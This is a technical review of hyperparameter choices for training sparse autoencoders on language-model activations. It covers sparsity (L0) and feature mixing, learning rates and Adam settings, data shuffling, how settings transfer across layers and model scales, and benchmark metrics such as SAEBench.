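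An example from the paper's proof shows how mixing features can lower the error. Suppose only one latent can fire, and features 1 and 2 both have size 1. Feature 1 appears alone on 40% of inputs, both features appear on another 40%, and neither appears on the rest. A latent that represents feature 1 exactly has no error when that feature is alone and an error of 1 when both are present, for an average of 0.4 across all inputs. A latent pointing along (0.6, 0.4) has errors of 0.308 and 0.077 in those two cases, for an average of 0.154.

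Chanin and Garriga-Alonso extend this to any number of features, for SAEs with tied weights and no biases. In that setting, the correct solution is not even a local minimum when $k$ is too low. But their proof implies positive mixing whenever features occur together and the SAE has to omit one, even if the features are uncorrelated. In the experiments, uncorrelated features did not mix, and negatively correlated ones mixed with the opposite sign. The biases in the trained SAEs may explain the difference, since an output bias can supply the average contribution of the omitted features, so that mixing helps only when features are correlated.

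The initial L0 also affects which features an SAE learns. On the larger dataset, an SAE that began at an L0 of 20 and moved down to 11 over 25,000 steps learned the correct features, while one that began at 2 and moved up to 11 kept many wrong ones. This supports both annealing $k$ downward and raising $\lambda$ from zero, because each approaches the final L0 from above. It also suggests that an automatic controller should avoid letting L0 fall below its target.

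For JumpReLU SAEs with Anthropic's tanh penalty, L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of $\lambda$. If the same holds on language models, the choice of $\lambda$ between 10 and 20 in the January recipe may matter less than it seems.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the decoder. If many latents contain a component of the same feature, their directions become more alike. For an SAE with $m$ latents, the metric is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder columns,

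$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(d_i, d_j) \rvert ,$$

which was lowest at the true L0 on the artificial data. They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. In both models, similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used a few latents at a time, on over 100 tasks, also did best near 200. Most public SAEs that the researchers checked had an L0 below 100.

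The evidence for an L0 near 200 is weaker than the evidence that mixing can happen. On one Gemma layer, the metric was almost flat over a wide range of higher L0 values, and the researchers recommend using it mainly to rule out values that are clearly too low. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely, so there may be no single L0 that is right for every latent. The best L0 also depends on the SAE's width. When an SAE had only 25 latents for the 50 artificial features, the best value fell from 11 to about 7.6.

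The forum post *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* argues that only the true L0 is valid. A second post, *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, makes the same case. It reports a third dataset, with a true L0 of 5, where an SAE trained at $k = 4$ had an error of 0.42, lower than the 0.53 from the correct SAE when cut from five active latents to four. The post also describes an SAE trained on the sum of two errors, one with too few active latents and one with too many. With the right weighting, this recovered the true features without requiring knowledge of the true L0. One commenter agreed that L0 matters, insofar as the goal is to extract a model's true features.

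These results appear to conflict with Google DeepMind's. On artificial data, a dictionary trained at low L0 reconstructs better at that L0, whereas DeepMind's dictionary trained at an L0 of 99 did better even at an L0 of 20. DeepMind used L1 SAEs and measured the language model's loss, so the damage from a strong L1 penalty may have outweighed any gain from mixing features. Both results still support training at a higher L0 than has been common.

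No outside group seems to have tested the claim about wrong features directly. The closest independent evidence is older and comes from OpenAI, whose classifier scores on GPT-2 Small also peaked at an intermediate $k$.

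## Learning rate, optimizer and data order

For a given sparsity coefficient, the optimizer settings and the order of the data affect how close training gets to the best possible SAE and how many latents die in the process. Published learning rates range from 0.00001 to 0.0012, and batch sizes from 64 to 131,072 activation vectors. Few of these choices were published with a test that varied only that setting.

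### Six recipes side by side

The last row of the table describes a run from *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), which used the SAELens library with its default values for any setting the paper does not list.

| Recipe | Learning rate | Batch size | Warmup | Decay | Gradient clipping | Adam's β1, β2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | 0.001, by Conmy's account | 8,192 | None stated | None | None stated | Not stated |
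| Conmy, 2023 | 0.0012 | 4,096 | 1,000 steps, repeated after each resampling | None stated | None stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, April 2024 | 0.00005 | 2,048 or 4,096 | None stated | Linear to zero over last 20% | At 1 | 0.9, 0.999 |
| *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024 | Swept on small SAEs, then extrapolated | 131,072 | None | None | GPT-4 runs only | 0.9, 0.999 |
| Anthropic, January 2025 | 0.0002 | 32,768 | None stated | Linear to zero over last 20% | At 1 | 0.9, 0.999 |
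| *Self-Ablating Transformers*, 2025 | 0.00001 | 4,096 | None | Last 20% | Library default | Library default |

Gradient clipping shrinks the whole gradient whenever its length exceeds a limit. In Adam, β1 and β2 set how slowly old values fade from the running averages of the gradients and of their squares, respectively.

The SAELens run copies the proportions of Anthropic's April 2024 recipe, with 20,000 decay steps and 5,000 steps of rising $\lambda$ out of 100,000. It lists its scheduler as "constant" and the decay steps on a separate line, so a reader who checks only the scheduler would miss the decay. The SAELens tutorial uses the same proportions over 30,000 steps. The OpenMOSS tutorial's example uses a learning rate of 0.0001.

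### How a high learning rate kills latents

Bricken and colleagues list a high learning rate among the causes of dead latents, and Conmy also saw latents die more slowly at lower rates. The likely reason is the size of Adam's steps, which stay close to the learning rate $\eta$ even when the gradient is small. If all of a latent's encoder weights move against an input $x$, the latent's value on that input changes in one step by

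$$\Delta z \approx -\eta \sum_j \lvert x_j \rvert .$$

For an activation with 512 entries of typical size 0.8, the sum of their sizes is about 410. At a learning rate of 0.001, a latent's value falls by 0.41 per step, so a latent with a value of 1 stops firing on this input after three steps. At 0.00005, it takes about 50 steps. These are worst-case figures, because gradients from different inputs partly cancel. But a latent that falls below zero on every input receives no gradients to correct it, unlike one that rises too far, which keeps firing.

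Small batches make the problem worse for rare latents. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 appears in 2% of batches of 2,048 vectors, 8% of batches of 8,192 and 73% of batches of 131,072. With a small batch, each update to the latent usually reflects a single input, and Adam does not take a smaller step to compensate.

The best rate also depends on the length of the run. In Conmy's experiments, lower rates raised L0 without improving loss recovered, so Conmy chose 0.0012. The differences were small, and Conmy had stopped these runs very early. Bricken and colleagues had preferred lower rates, provided that training ran long enough. OpenAI also found that the best rate for training to convergence was about a quarter of the best rate for a fixed amount of compute.

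### Warmup after resampling

Conmy ranked five parts of the recipe by importance: SAE width, resampling, learning-rate warmup, learning rate, and shuffling. Only warmup was missing from the 2023 paper. Conmy started at a tenth of the normal rate, raised it to the full rate over 1,000 steps along a cosine curve, and repeated this after each resampling. Sam Marks had independently added this to another codebase.

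The change clearly increased loss recovered in SAEs with 131,000 latents, and Conmy also tested it at 65,000. The runs without warmup had trained for longer, so extra training does not explain the gain.

The benefit plausibly comes from how Adam corrects its running averages. They start at zero, and Adam compensates using a count of the steps taken so far. By the first resampling, that correction has largely faded. If the code sets the averages for the resampled weights back to zero but keeps the step count, a steady gradient first moves those weights by about three times the learning rate. This multiple climbs to 6.6 after a dozen steps and is still 1.3 after 1,000. The latents that resampling has just revived would then take the largest steps of any in the SAE and risk dying again. Conmy's warmup keeps the multiple from rising above about 1.3.

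Recipes without resampling don't need repeated warmups, but some still use one warmup at the start. According to Stevens, Google used a cosine warmup over the first 1,000 steps.

### Decay to zero

In 2023, Anthropic's team tried lowering the learning rate during training and saw no further gain. Both of its later recipes lower the rate to zero over the last fifth of the run. The team judged changes mainly by training loss, so this decay probably reduced the loss at some point, but Anthropic published no comparison.

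The two findings don't directly conflict, because too much else changed. By April 2024, the learning rate was 20 times lower, the default run had 200,000 steps instead of a million, and the batch was half the size or less. The team had also changed the penalty, the decoder norms and the initialization. The January 2025 recipe then replaced the activation function and changed the penalty again.

The shorter run may be the most relevant difference. If low rates work best but need many steps, a schedule that starts higher and ends at zero gets some of the benefit in less time. After a million steps at a low rate, decay has less left to improve. But this does not explain how the April recipe could use both a much lower rate and a fifth of the steps. A weight that moves by the learning rate at every step could move a total distance of 1,000 under the 2023 recipe and only 9 under the April one.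 With the new initialization, the weights may not have needed to move as far, since each latent's encoder already matches its decoder and the short decoder columns change direction quickly.

OpenAI tried several decay schedules and found that none consistently reduced the number of tokens needed to converge, which is a different measure from the final loss. OpenAI also evaluated a running average of the SAE's weights, which keeps 99.9% of its old value at each step and so covers roughly the last 1,000 steps. Averaging smooths out some of the same step-to-step noise that decay removes, so decay may have had less noise left to remove. OpenAI reports that averaging made training slightly more tolerant of high learning rates. It also noticed, without a formal test, that the number of dead latents fell when it lowered the learning rate of an SAE trained for a fixed compute budget.

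### Batch size, epsilon and clipping

Anthropic's default batch grew from at most 4,096 vectors in April 2024 to 32,768 in January 2025. In both posts, the team believed its batch size was below the critical batch size, the point beyond which larger batches no longer save a proportional number of steps. The learning rate also quadrupled. A common rule for Adam scales the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, which here gives a factor of 2.8 to 4. The change of architecture could also have changed the best rate.

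OpenAI chose a batch size of 131,072 to spread the work over many processors. On GPT-2 Small, SAEs trained with different batch sizes converged to the same error when the other settings suited the batch size. But batch size substantially affected the error at a fixed compute budget. It therefore matters more in runs that stop before convergence, such as the one that trained OpenAI's SAE with 16 million latents.

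A large batch also brings in a setting that most recipes leave at its default. Adam's update to a weight is

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon},$$

where $m$ and $v$ are the running averages of the gradient and its square, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a latent fires once per batch, and that one firing gives a weight a gradient of 0.001. Averaged over 131,072 vectors, the gradient is about $7.6 \times 10^{-9}$. With the usual $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, a steady gradient of this size moves the weight by only 43% of the learning rate. OpenAI's value, $6.25 \times 10^{-10}$, raises this to 92%. The default would therefore have slowed learning most for the rarest latents. OpenAI went lower still in some of its largest runs, and found that the exact value made little difference once it was small enough.

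*Beyond the Hard Budget* uses the same $\varepsilon$ with batches of 2,048. At that batch size, the gradient in the example would be 64 times larger, and even the default $\varepsilon$ would allow 98% of the full step, so the setting is harmless but mostly unnecessary.

Clipping limits are similarly hard to transfer between recipes because their effect depends on the scale of the loss. If one SAE sums the squared error over 4,096 entries and another averages it, a reconstruction gradient of length 100 in the first has length 0.024 in the second, too short for a limit of 1 to apply. OpenAI needed clipping to keep its GPT-4 runs stable at higher learning rates, but did not use it for the GPT-2 runs. Clipping affected the error at a fixed compute budget but not the error at convergence. In April 2024, Anthropic suggested that a better initialization might let it remove clipping, but the January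 2025 recipe still includes it.

### Adam's β1 and pruning

In February 2024, Anthropic listed changes that had improved its SAE training, including a new β1 setting and pruning, which generally means removing parts of a network that contribute little. It withdrew both in March, in the same update that withdrew ghost gradients. Its April recipe sets β1 to 0.9 and has no pruning step.

Google DeepMind had meanwhile tested the recommendation to set β1 to zero, which makes Adam use the current gradient instead of an average of recent ones. At three sites in a two-layer model, this typically improved the trade-off between L0 and loss recovered, sometimes had no effect, and never made it worse. The team therefore made zero its default, even though it knew that Anthropic no longer saw a benefit, and later trained *Gemma Scope* with that setting.

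The benefit may come from removing the leftover momentum that Wang and colleagues blamed for some dead latents. If a steady gradient has pushed a latent down until it stops activating, each weight still moves by a further nine times the learning rate in total when β1 is 0.9. In the earlier example with a rate of 0.001, that lowers the latent's value by another 3.7. When β1 is zero, the weights stop moving at once. If so, a recipe in which few latents die would gain little from setting β1 to zero, which fits Anthropic's reversal. Google DeepMind measured only L0 and loss recovered in this test, so its results do not show whether fewer latents died.

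The size of the gain is also uncertain, because Google DeepMind gives the default β1 as 0.99 rather than the usual 0.9. If 0.99 is not a mistake, the team compared β1 = 0 with a setting that averages gradients over many more steps than usual, and the leftover movement would be about 100 times the learning rate.

β1 also changed the result of another test. Removing the input bias made SAEs slightly worse with β1 at 0.99 but made little difference with β1 at zero. Since the input bias can be folded into the encoder, it can help only by changing the path that training takes. The team also tried letting decoder columns be shorter than one, another of Anthropic's February suggestions, and saw no effect on performance.

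OpenAI found no major benefit from tuning β1 or β2. In November 2025, Stevens still saw "no clear consensus" on them.

### The shuffling puzzle

Anthropic has shuffled activations in every recipe since 2023. Bricken and colleagues warned that too many tokens from the same passage could cause more latents to die. Conmy expected training without shuffling to go much worse, but the three unshuffled SAEs seemed better than the runs with all of Conmy's preferred settings. No other run beat any of the three on both L0 and loss recovered.

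Conmy normally shuffled a buffer of 524,288 tokens, taken from passages of 128 tokens. A batch of 4,096 tokens from a freshly filled buffer would include tokens from about 2,600 passages. Without shuffling, a batch of that size would cover only 32 passages. Conmy's data loader still shuffled the order of the documents, so successive batches covered different texts, but the tokens within each batch were closely related.

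This should matter most for features tied to a topic. Suppose a feature occurs in 1% of passages, and on 10% of the tokens in those passages. In a shuffled run, about 98% of batches contain the feature, usually a few times. In an unshuffled run, only 28% do, and a batch with one such passage contains it about 13 times. A feature for a common word, spread evenly over texts, would appear about equally often in both runs. Average scores on a one-layer model may depend mainly on common-word features, and could then miss any harm to topic features.

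Conmy's evidence comes from short runs and a small test set, and some of the shuffling runs were even shorter. Bricken and colleagues trained on more than 30 times as much data as most of Conmy's runs, which gave latents much more time to die. Conmy had checked that the training and test data were separate. An early result on another model did not show whether shuffling helped or hurt, and Conmy did not recommend dropping it. The three runs give reason to doubt that shuffling affects loss recovered much in short runs, but they provide little evidence about its effect on dead latents or rare features in long ones.

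Anthropic's related advice never to repeat data has not held up as a general rule. OpenAI trained its ReLU baselines with resampling for eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens, and few latents died. *Beyond the Hard Budget* makes 50 passes over its image data.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers have not settled on one schedule:

| Source | Learning rate | Batch size | Warmup | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
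| *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* | 0.0003 | 2,048 | 1,000 steps | From 80% of the run |
| *SynthSAEBench* | 0.0003 | 1,024 | None stated | Linear to zero over last third |
| *Beyond the Hard Budget* | 0.0001 | 2,048 | None stated | None stated |

*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a 500-step warmup, a cosine decay to zero and a batch size of 16,384. It searches for the best learning rate separately in each setting, which avoids relying on a default but requires many more runs.

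*AlignSAE* (2025) comes closest to a direct test of learning rate decay. It keeps the rate at 0.001 throughout, after preliminary experiments in which cosine decay brought no improvement. This agrees with Anthropic's 2023 result but is weak evidence about large SAEs trained without labels. *AlignSAE* uses batches of only 64 samples and trains in two stages, the second of which ties latents to chosen concepts. The paper also says that it did not tune its settings for the best performance.

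Cost is one reason for the lack of controlled tests. The forum post *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* estimates that properly evaluating one change on language models costs $1,000 or more, because the scores are noisy and each comparison needs several random seeds and L0 values. The post instead used Anthropic's model Claude to look for improvements on the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench*, where training one SAE takes about 20 minutes on a single graphics processor. None of the five changes that worked involved the learning rate, Adam or the order of the data. The post leaves out the ideas that failed, so Claude may have tried changing some of these settings without success.

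At that speed, comparing three learning rates with and without decay, at three L0 values and with three seeds each, would take 54 runs and 18 hours. The results might not apply to language models, though. One of Claude's successful changes, a modified encoder, seemed to fail on them at the setting that had worked on the artificial data.

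## How well settings carry over between layers, sites and model sizes

Many of the tests described so far used a single site in a small model, so anyone training an SAE elsewhere has to decide which settings to copy. In April 2024, Anthropic tried to make at least the sparsity coefficient transferable by scaling activations to a mean norm of $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions at the site.

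### One coefficient at three sites

Anthropic's post describing this recipe includes nine small runs that give some idea of how well the scaling worked. Each run trained an SAE with 131,072 latents for 200,000 steps on batches of 4,096 vectors.

| Site | $\lambda$ | L0 | Normalized MSE | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | 2 | 99.6 | 0.031 | 98.3% |
| One-layer model, MLP | 5 | 38.7 | 0.066 | 96.4% |
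| One-layer model, MLP | 10 | 20.1 | 0.131 | 91.4% |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 2 | 264.0 | 0.068 | 96.8% |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 5 | 69.9 | 0.125 | 92.9% |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 10 | 26.5 | 0.185 | 88.4% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 2 | 81.6 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

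L0 is about twice as high on the four-layer model's MLP as on its residual stream at the default $\lambda$ of 5, and about three times as high at 2 and 10. Raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 10 divides L0 by 5 in the one-layer model but by 9 or 10 at both sites in the four-layer model, so no single correction factor would make the three sites match. By interpolation between the runs, the one-layer SAE needs a $\lambda$ of about 2.8 to match the four-layer MLP's L0 at 5, and about 7.5 to match its L0 at 10.

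Scaling gives the activations at different sites the same average norm, but they can still differ in how many features they contain and how strong each feature is. Suppose every activation at one site is the sum of 4 perpendicular features of strength 5, and every activation at another is the sum of 100 perpendicular features of strength 1. The norm is 10 in both cases. With $\lambda = 5$, a latent is worth activating only if it contributes more than 2.5, so the best SAE uses 4 latents at the first site and none at the second. With $\lambda = 1$, the cutoff is 0.5, and the best SAE uses 4 latents at the first site and 100 at the second.

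The choice of $\sqrt{n}$ probably explains part of the gap within the four-layer model. An MLP usually has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, as in Anthropic's 2023 model with 512 and 128. After scaling, MLP activations are then twice as long on average, so the same $\lambda$ penalizes them half as strongly relative to their length. If the four-layer model has these proportions, an MLP run should be compared with a residual-stream run at half the $\lambda$. The MLP's L0 is 26.5 at $\lambda = 10$, against 33.2 for the residual stream at $\lambda = 5$. At $\lambda = 5$ the MLP's L0 is 69.9, against an interpolated value of about 66 for the residual stream at $\lambda = 2.5$. These comparisons remove most of the difference, but Anthropic's post does not give the model's dimensions, so this explanation is only a guess.

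### Neurons and outputs of the same MLP

The better training method can differ even between two sites in the same MLP. When Google DeepMind compared resampling with ghost gradients on a one-layer model, resampling did comparatively better on the MLP's neuron activations and ghost gradients did comparatively better on its outputs. This surprised the team because the outputs are just the neuron activations multiplied by a fixed matrix, plus a constant. Multiplying each decoder direction by that matrix therefore turns any sparse code for the neurons into an equally sparse code for the outputs.

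The reconstruction error does not carry over in the same way. Suppose the matrix stretches one direction tenfold and leaves another unchanged. An SAE that is off by 1 in each direction on the neurons has squared errors of 1 and 1 there, but 100 and 1 on the outputs. An SAE trained on the outputs will therefore use more of its latents for the stretched direction. Resampling and ghost gradients both direct dead latents toward whatever the SAE reconstructs badly, so their targets also depend on the site.

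As a simpler explanation, the team suggested that it might not have tuned the hyperparameters enough at each site, and that with more tuning the curves for the two sites might overlap. In that case, either method's apparent advantage came partly from settings that happened to suit one site. The same doubt applies to any comparison of methods that uses one site and one set of hyperparameters, including several in the earlier sections.

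Learning rates seem to carry over between sites better than revival methods do. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* compared learning rates across the layers of GPT-2 Small, using the outputs of the attention block and the MLP and the residual stream after each. The best learning rate varied with the layer and the site, but all the best values were within a factor of two of each other.

### Variation with depth

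The public GPT-2 Small SAEs with the misplaced ReLU in their ghost gradients show what can happen when someone uses the same settings at every layer without scaling the activations. Their developer trained all 12 with about 25,000 latents, a learning rate of 0.0004 and a sparsity coefficient of 0.00008. Five of the layers, numbered from 0, gave these results:

| Layer | L0 | Variance left unexplained | Latents alive |
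|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0.9% | 80% |
| 3 | 26 | 3.0% | 86% |
| 6 | 50 | 6.1% | 100% |
| 9 | 71 | 8.0% | 100% |
| 11 | 59 | 6.7% | 100% |

Activation norms grow with depth in this model, so a fixed coefficient penalizes later layers less. That can explain why L0 rises and fewer latents die. A weaker penalty should also have improved reconstruction, but the unexplained variance rose roughly ninefold between layers 0 and 9, so the later layers must be harder to reconstruct for reasons other than scale.

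OpenAI's sweep over the same model supports this. It used TopK SAEs, which have no sparsity coefficient, and scaled every activation to length one. Normalized MSE still rose with depth until the last two layers, where it fell. The SAEs for earlier layers also needed noticeably more tokens to converge. If the SAEs for all layers train on the same number of tokens, the early ones may therefore stop further from their best result, even though their errors look lower.

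Zhuo and colleagues made the most detailed measurements by layer, using cross-layer transcoders trained on the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B. When every layer had exactly 10 active latents, the unexplained variance was about 5% to 12% in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. They then kept the same total of 360 active latents but selected the strongest from all layers together. Most of layers 10 to 22 then had 12 to 14 active latents each, while the last layer had fewer than one on average.

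Pooling improved 27 of the 36 layers and made the last nine worse. The average unexplained variance fell only from 27.6% to 27.1%, so using an equal $k$ at every layer does little harm on average. The largest improvement was 2.0 percentage points, in layer 1, while layers 15 to 19, the hardest to reconstruct, improved by 1.3 to 1.6 points. These numbers may not apply directly to SAEs, because a latent in a cross-layer transcoder can help reconstruct every later layer. An early latent therefore contributes more than it would in an ordinary SAE, and late layers can be reconstructed with few latents of their own.

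### From small models to Claude 3 Sonnet

Ghost gradients helped Anthropic much more on one-layer models than on larger ones. In Google DeepMind's tests, however, the ranking of methods for reviving dead features stayed much the same up to Pythia-2.8B. Such a ranking can therefore hold across model sizes even if the need for these methods changes.

The rate of dead latents changed much more. In its April 2024 post, Anthropic reported that less than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, and that it had widened its SAEs to several million latents "without issues". A month later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, all with a sparsity coefficient of 5:

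| Width | Dead latents | Latents alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

Both publications count a latent as dead if it does not activate for 10 million tokens, so a change of definition does not explain the difference. The April post does not give a width for its figure, and its only runs with a stated width have 131,072 latents. Anthropic's statement that wider SAEs caused no issues referred to the training loss, which kept falling as the width grew. The loss can fall even when many latents are dead, since the SAE with 34 million latents still had more than four times as many active ones as the next largest.

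The fixed window is stricter for a wider SAE. In each of the three SAEs, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, so living latents fired on average at most about 2,900 times per 10 million tokens in the narrowest SAE and about 260 times in the widest. Many latents fire far less often than average, so some of those counted as dead may represent real but very rare features. A later edition, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), lists as a key result that the width an SAE needs to have a latent for a concept depends systematically on how common the concept is. Rare concepts are therefore a main reason to train a very wide SAE, but their latents are the most likely to be counted as dead.

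Initialization is another possible cause. Anthropic warned in April that the reconstruction loss at the start of training grew with the width, and that this might cause problems in very wide SAEs. The effect follows from the recipe. With $m$ latents, decoder columns of length $c$ in random directions, an encoder equal to the decoder's transpose and zero biases, about half the latents fire on any input, and the first reconstruction is approximately

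$$\hat{x} \approx \frac{m\,c^2}{2n}\,x .$$

In a model with 4,096 dimensions and the suggested $c = 0.1$, the SAE's first output is 0.16 times the input with 131,072 latents, 1.3 times with 1 million and 41 times with 34 million. Even at $c = 0.05$, the shortest length Anthropic mentions, the widest SAE would start with an output 10 times too large. When the output is too large, training pushes down nearly every latent that fires, useful or not, and some may never recover. Templeton and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they do not state the model's dimensions or the starting length they used. But in January 2025, Anthropic switched to an initialization whose first output does not grow with the width.

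The coefficient of 5 may not have been equivalent in the two publications either. In April, activations were scaled so that their mean norm was $\sqrt{n}$. The May paper describes setting their mean squared norm to $n$, which gives the same result only if all activations have the same norm. If one token in 64 has a norm ten times that of the others, the May version makes the activations 29% smaller, so a coefficient of 5 acts like 7 under the April convention. The paper refers to the April post for the details, so the difference may be only in the wording.

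Templeton and colleagues expected that a better training procedure could reduce the number of dead latents. OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, using the AuxK loss and initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, and only 7% of its latents were dead by the same definition. A high share of dead latents is therefore not inevitable, even for a very wide SAE trained on a large model.

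### Scaling laws for hyperparameters

If the best settings change with size, a researcher can try to measure how they change and extrapolate. Researchers already did this for language models, by fitting curves called scaling laws to a series of small training runs. In April 2024, Anthropic applied the idea to SAEs on a four-layer model, and the team then used it to plan the large runs on Claude 3 Sonnet:

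1. Fix $\lambda$, so that losses are comparable, and train many small SAEs with different widths and numbers of steps. The compute for a run is proportional to the product of the two.
2. For each compute budget, find the width and number of steps that give the lowest loss. Both grew approximately as power laws of the budget, with the width growing somewhat faster.
3. At several of these optimal points, try different learning rates. The best rate also fell approximately as a power law of the budget.
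4. Extend the curves to the budget of the large run, and try only a narrow range of learning rates around the predicted value.

Anthropic describes these trends without giving their exponents, and the Claude 3 Sonnet paper leaves the units off some of its plots because the model is proprietary, so other groups can copy the procedure but not the results. Anthropic also expected the details to vary with the model, layer and optimizer settings, so each new model needs its own small runs.

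The procedure relies on training loss as a guide to quality. Templeton and colleagues found that a low loss at a coefficient of 5 tended to go with interpretable latents and fewer dead ones, but they called it an imperfect measure. They used the procedure to choose the number of training steps for their largest SAE, and almost two-thirds of its latents were dead, which shows one way the measure can fail.

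*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* raises another objection. A wider SAE with the same $k$ has more combinations of latents to choose from, so it reaches a low error more easily, and a comparison of errors across widths is not entirely fair. For a language model, the predictions are what matters, but for an SAE, the latents are. The paper therefore also studies SAEs trained until the error stops falling. For an SAE with $m$ latents, it finds

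$$\eta_{\max} \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}, \qquad T \propto m^{0.6} \text{ (GPT-2 Small)}, \qquad T \propto m^{0.65} \text{ (GPT-4)},$$

where $\eta_{\max}$ is the largest learning rate at which training still converges and $T$ is the number of tokens needed. If compute grows with the product of width and tokens, widening an SAE has the following effects:

| Width | Largest learning rate | Tokens, GPT-2 Small | Tokens, GPT-4 | Compute, GPT-4 |
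|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 4 | ÷ 2 | × 2.3 | × 2.5 | × 10 |
| × 16 | ÷ 4 | × 5.3 | × 6.1 | × 97 |
| × 128 | ÷ 11 | × 18 | × 23 | × 3,000 |

The last row shows an increase from 131,072 latents to 16 million. Reusing the smaller SAE's highest workable learning rate would make the larger SAE's rate 11 times too high. Reusing its token count would stop training after about 4% of the tokens the larger SAE needs.

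These exponents are approximate because OpenAI tried only a coarse set of learning rates, the number of tokens depends on the learning rate, and the individual fits are noisy, especially for GPT-4. The trend in tokens also has to break down eventually. With a fixed $k$, a latent in the widest SAE in the table fires, on average, about a fifth as many times during training as one in the narrowest. If that continued, the average latent would have almost no data to learn from.

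At $k = 32$, SAEs trained on larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same normalized MSE, and widening them reduced the error more slowly. OpenAI worked mainly at one depth, five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, and Anthropic worked mainly at the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. Their scaling laws therefore give little information about how the best settings vary between the layers of a large model.

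### Suites that cover every layer

Training SAEs on every layer of a model family requires settings that carry over, because tuning hundreds of SAEs separately would be impractical. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They used a learning rate of 0.00007 and a bandwidth of 0.001 in every run. They credit normalizing by a constant, which brings the mean squared norm to 1, with making settings transfer more reliably between layers and sites.

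A single learning rate is somewhat surprising given OpenAI's result. The widths in the collection range from about 16,000 to 1 million latents, a factor of 64, and OpenAI's result implies that the largest usable rate should fall by a factor of 8 over that range. A rate low enough for the widest SAE would also work for the narrower ones, though it might train them more slowly than necessary. McDougall and colleagues do not compare the shared rate with one tuned for each width, so their suite shows only that one rate can be good enough.

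They did not rely on one sparsity coefficient to give the right L0 everywhere. Instead, they set a target $L^\star$ for each SAE and used the penalty

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^\star}\,(L_0 - L^\star)^2 ,$$

where $L_0$ is the number of active latents. Their targets for single-layer SAEs ranged from 10 to 150.

Models that read or write several layers at once needed more changes. McDougall and colleagues normalized each layer separately and initialized the weights from trained single-layer SAEs. Joining these SAEs produced many latents for the same concept at different layers, so they left out any latent too similar to one already taken from an earlier layer. The combined model started with far more active latents than they wanted, so they lowered the target L0 gradually over 50,000 steps to keep training stable.

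Zhuo and colleagues used the same quadratic penalty for their JumpReLU transcoders, with a target of 360 active latents per token, and ended with 452. The formula makes some overshoot likely, because each additional active latent raises the penalty by about $4\lambda(L_0 - L^\star)/L^\star$, which falls to zero at the target. With their $\lambda$ of 5, that increase is only 5.1 at 452 latents, while the squared norms of the normalized outputs add up to about 147,000 over the 36 layers. Raising $\lambda$ would bring L0 closer to the target, but many latents died if L0 fell too fast, so they had to tune $\lambda$ over repeated runs. The hyperparameter section of *Gemma Scope 2* gives no value for $\lambda$ that they could have copied, and they would have had to convert one anyway because they scaled activations to a norm of about 64 instead of 1.

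Their TopK transcoders didn't need this search, and they could vary the width and $k$ separately. Doubling the width lowered the unexplained variance by about 11%, and doubling $k$ lowered it by about 9%. They kept the learning rate fixed while widening the transcoders fourfold. OpenAI's rule would halve the largest usable rate over that range, so the measured benefit of width may be slightly off.

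*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) searched over learning rate, width and sparsity coefficient for ReLU SAEs on a one-layer model. It reused the learning rate for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, but searched again for $k$ on Pythia-160M and for the sparsity coefficient on Gemma 2 2B.

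## Whether training choices change the features found

Most tests so far measured training loss, dead latents, or L0 together with loss recovered. They show whether a choice lets an SAE reconstruct more at a given sparsity, but not whether the SAE finds different or more useful features. For example, Anthropic's first tanh penalty improved the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity but made the latents harder to interpret.

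Suppose a language model represents "mammal" along (1, 0) and "pig" along (0, 1), so that text about pigs has the activation (1, 1). An SAE with one latent per concept needs two active latents to reconstruct it. If the pig latent instead points along (1, 1), scaled to length one, it can reconstruct the activation by itself with a value of 1.41. L0, the number of active latents, falls from 2 to 1, the sum of latent values falls from 2 to 1.41, and the error stays at zero. But the mammal latent stays off whenever the text is about pigs, so anyone who uses it to detect mammals will miss the pigs. Researchers call this feature absorption, and it looks like an improvement on a plot of error against L0.

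### Where SAEBench disagrees with reconstruction

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, combined eight measurements into one suite:

| Metric | Test |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How much of the model's performance the reconstruction keeps |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a latent well enough to predict where it fires |
| Sparse probing | Whether a classifier can detect a labeled concept from a few latents |
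| Feature absorption | How often the main latents for a word's first letter fail and others take over |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents changes one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and leaves others alone |
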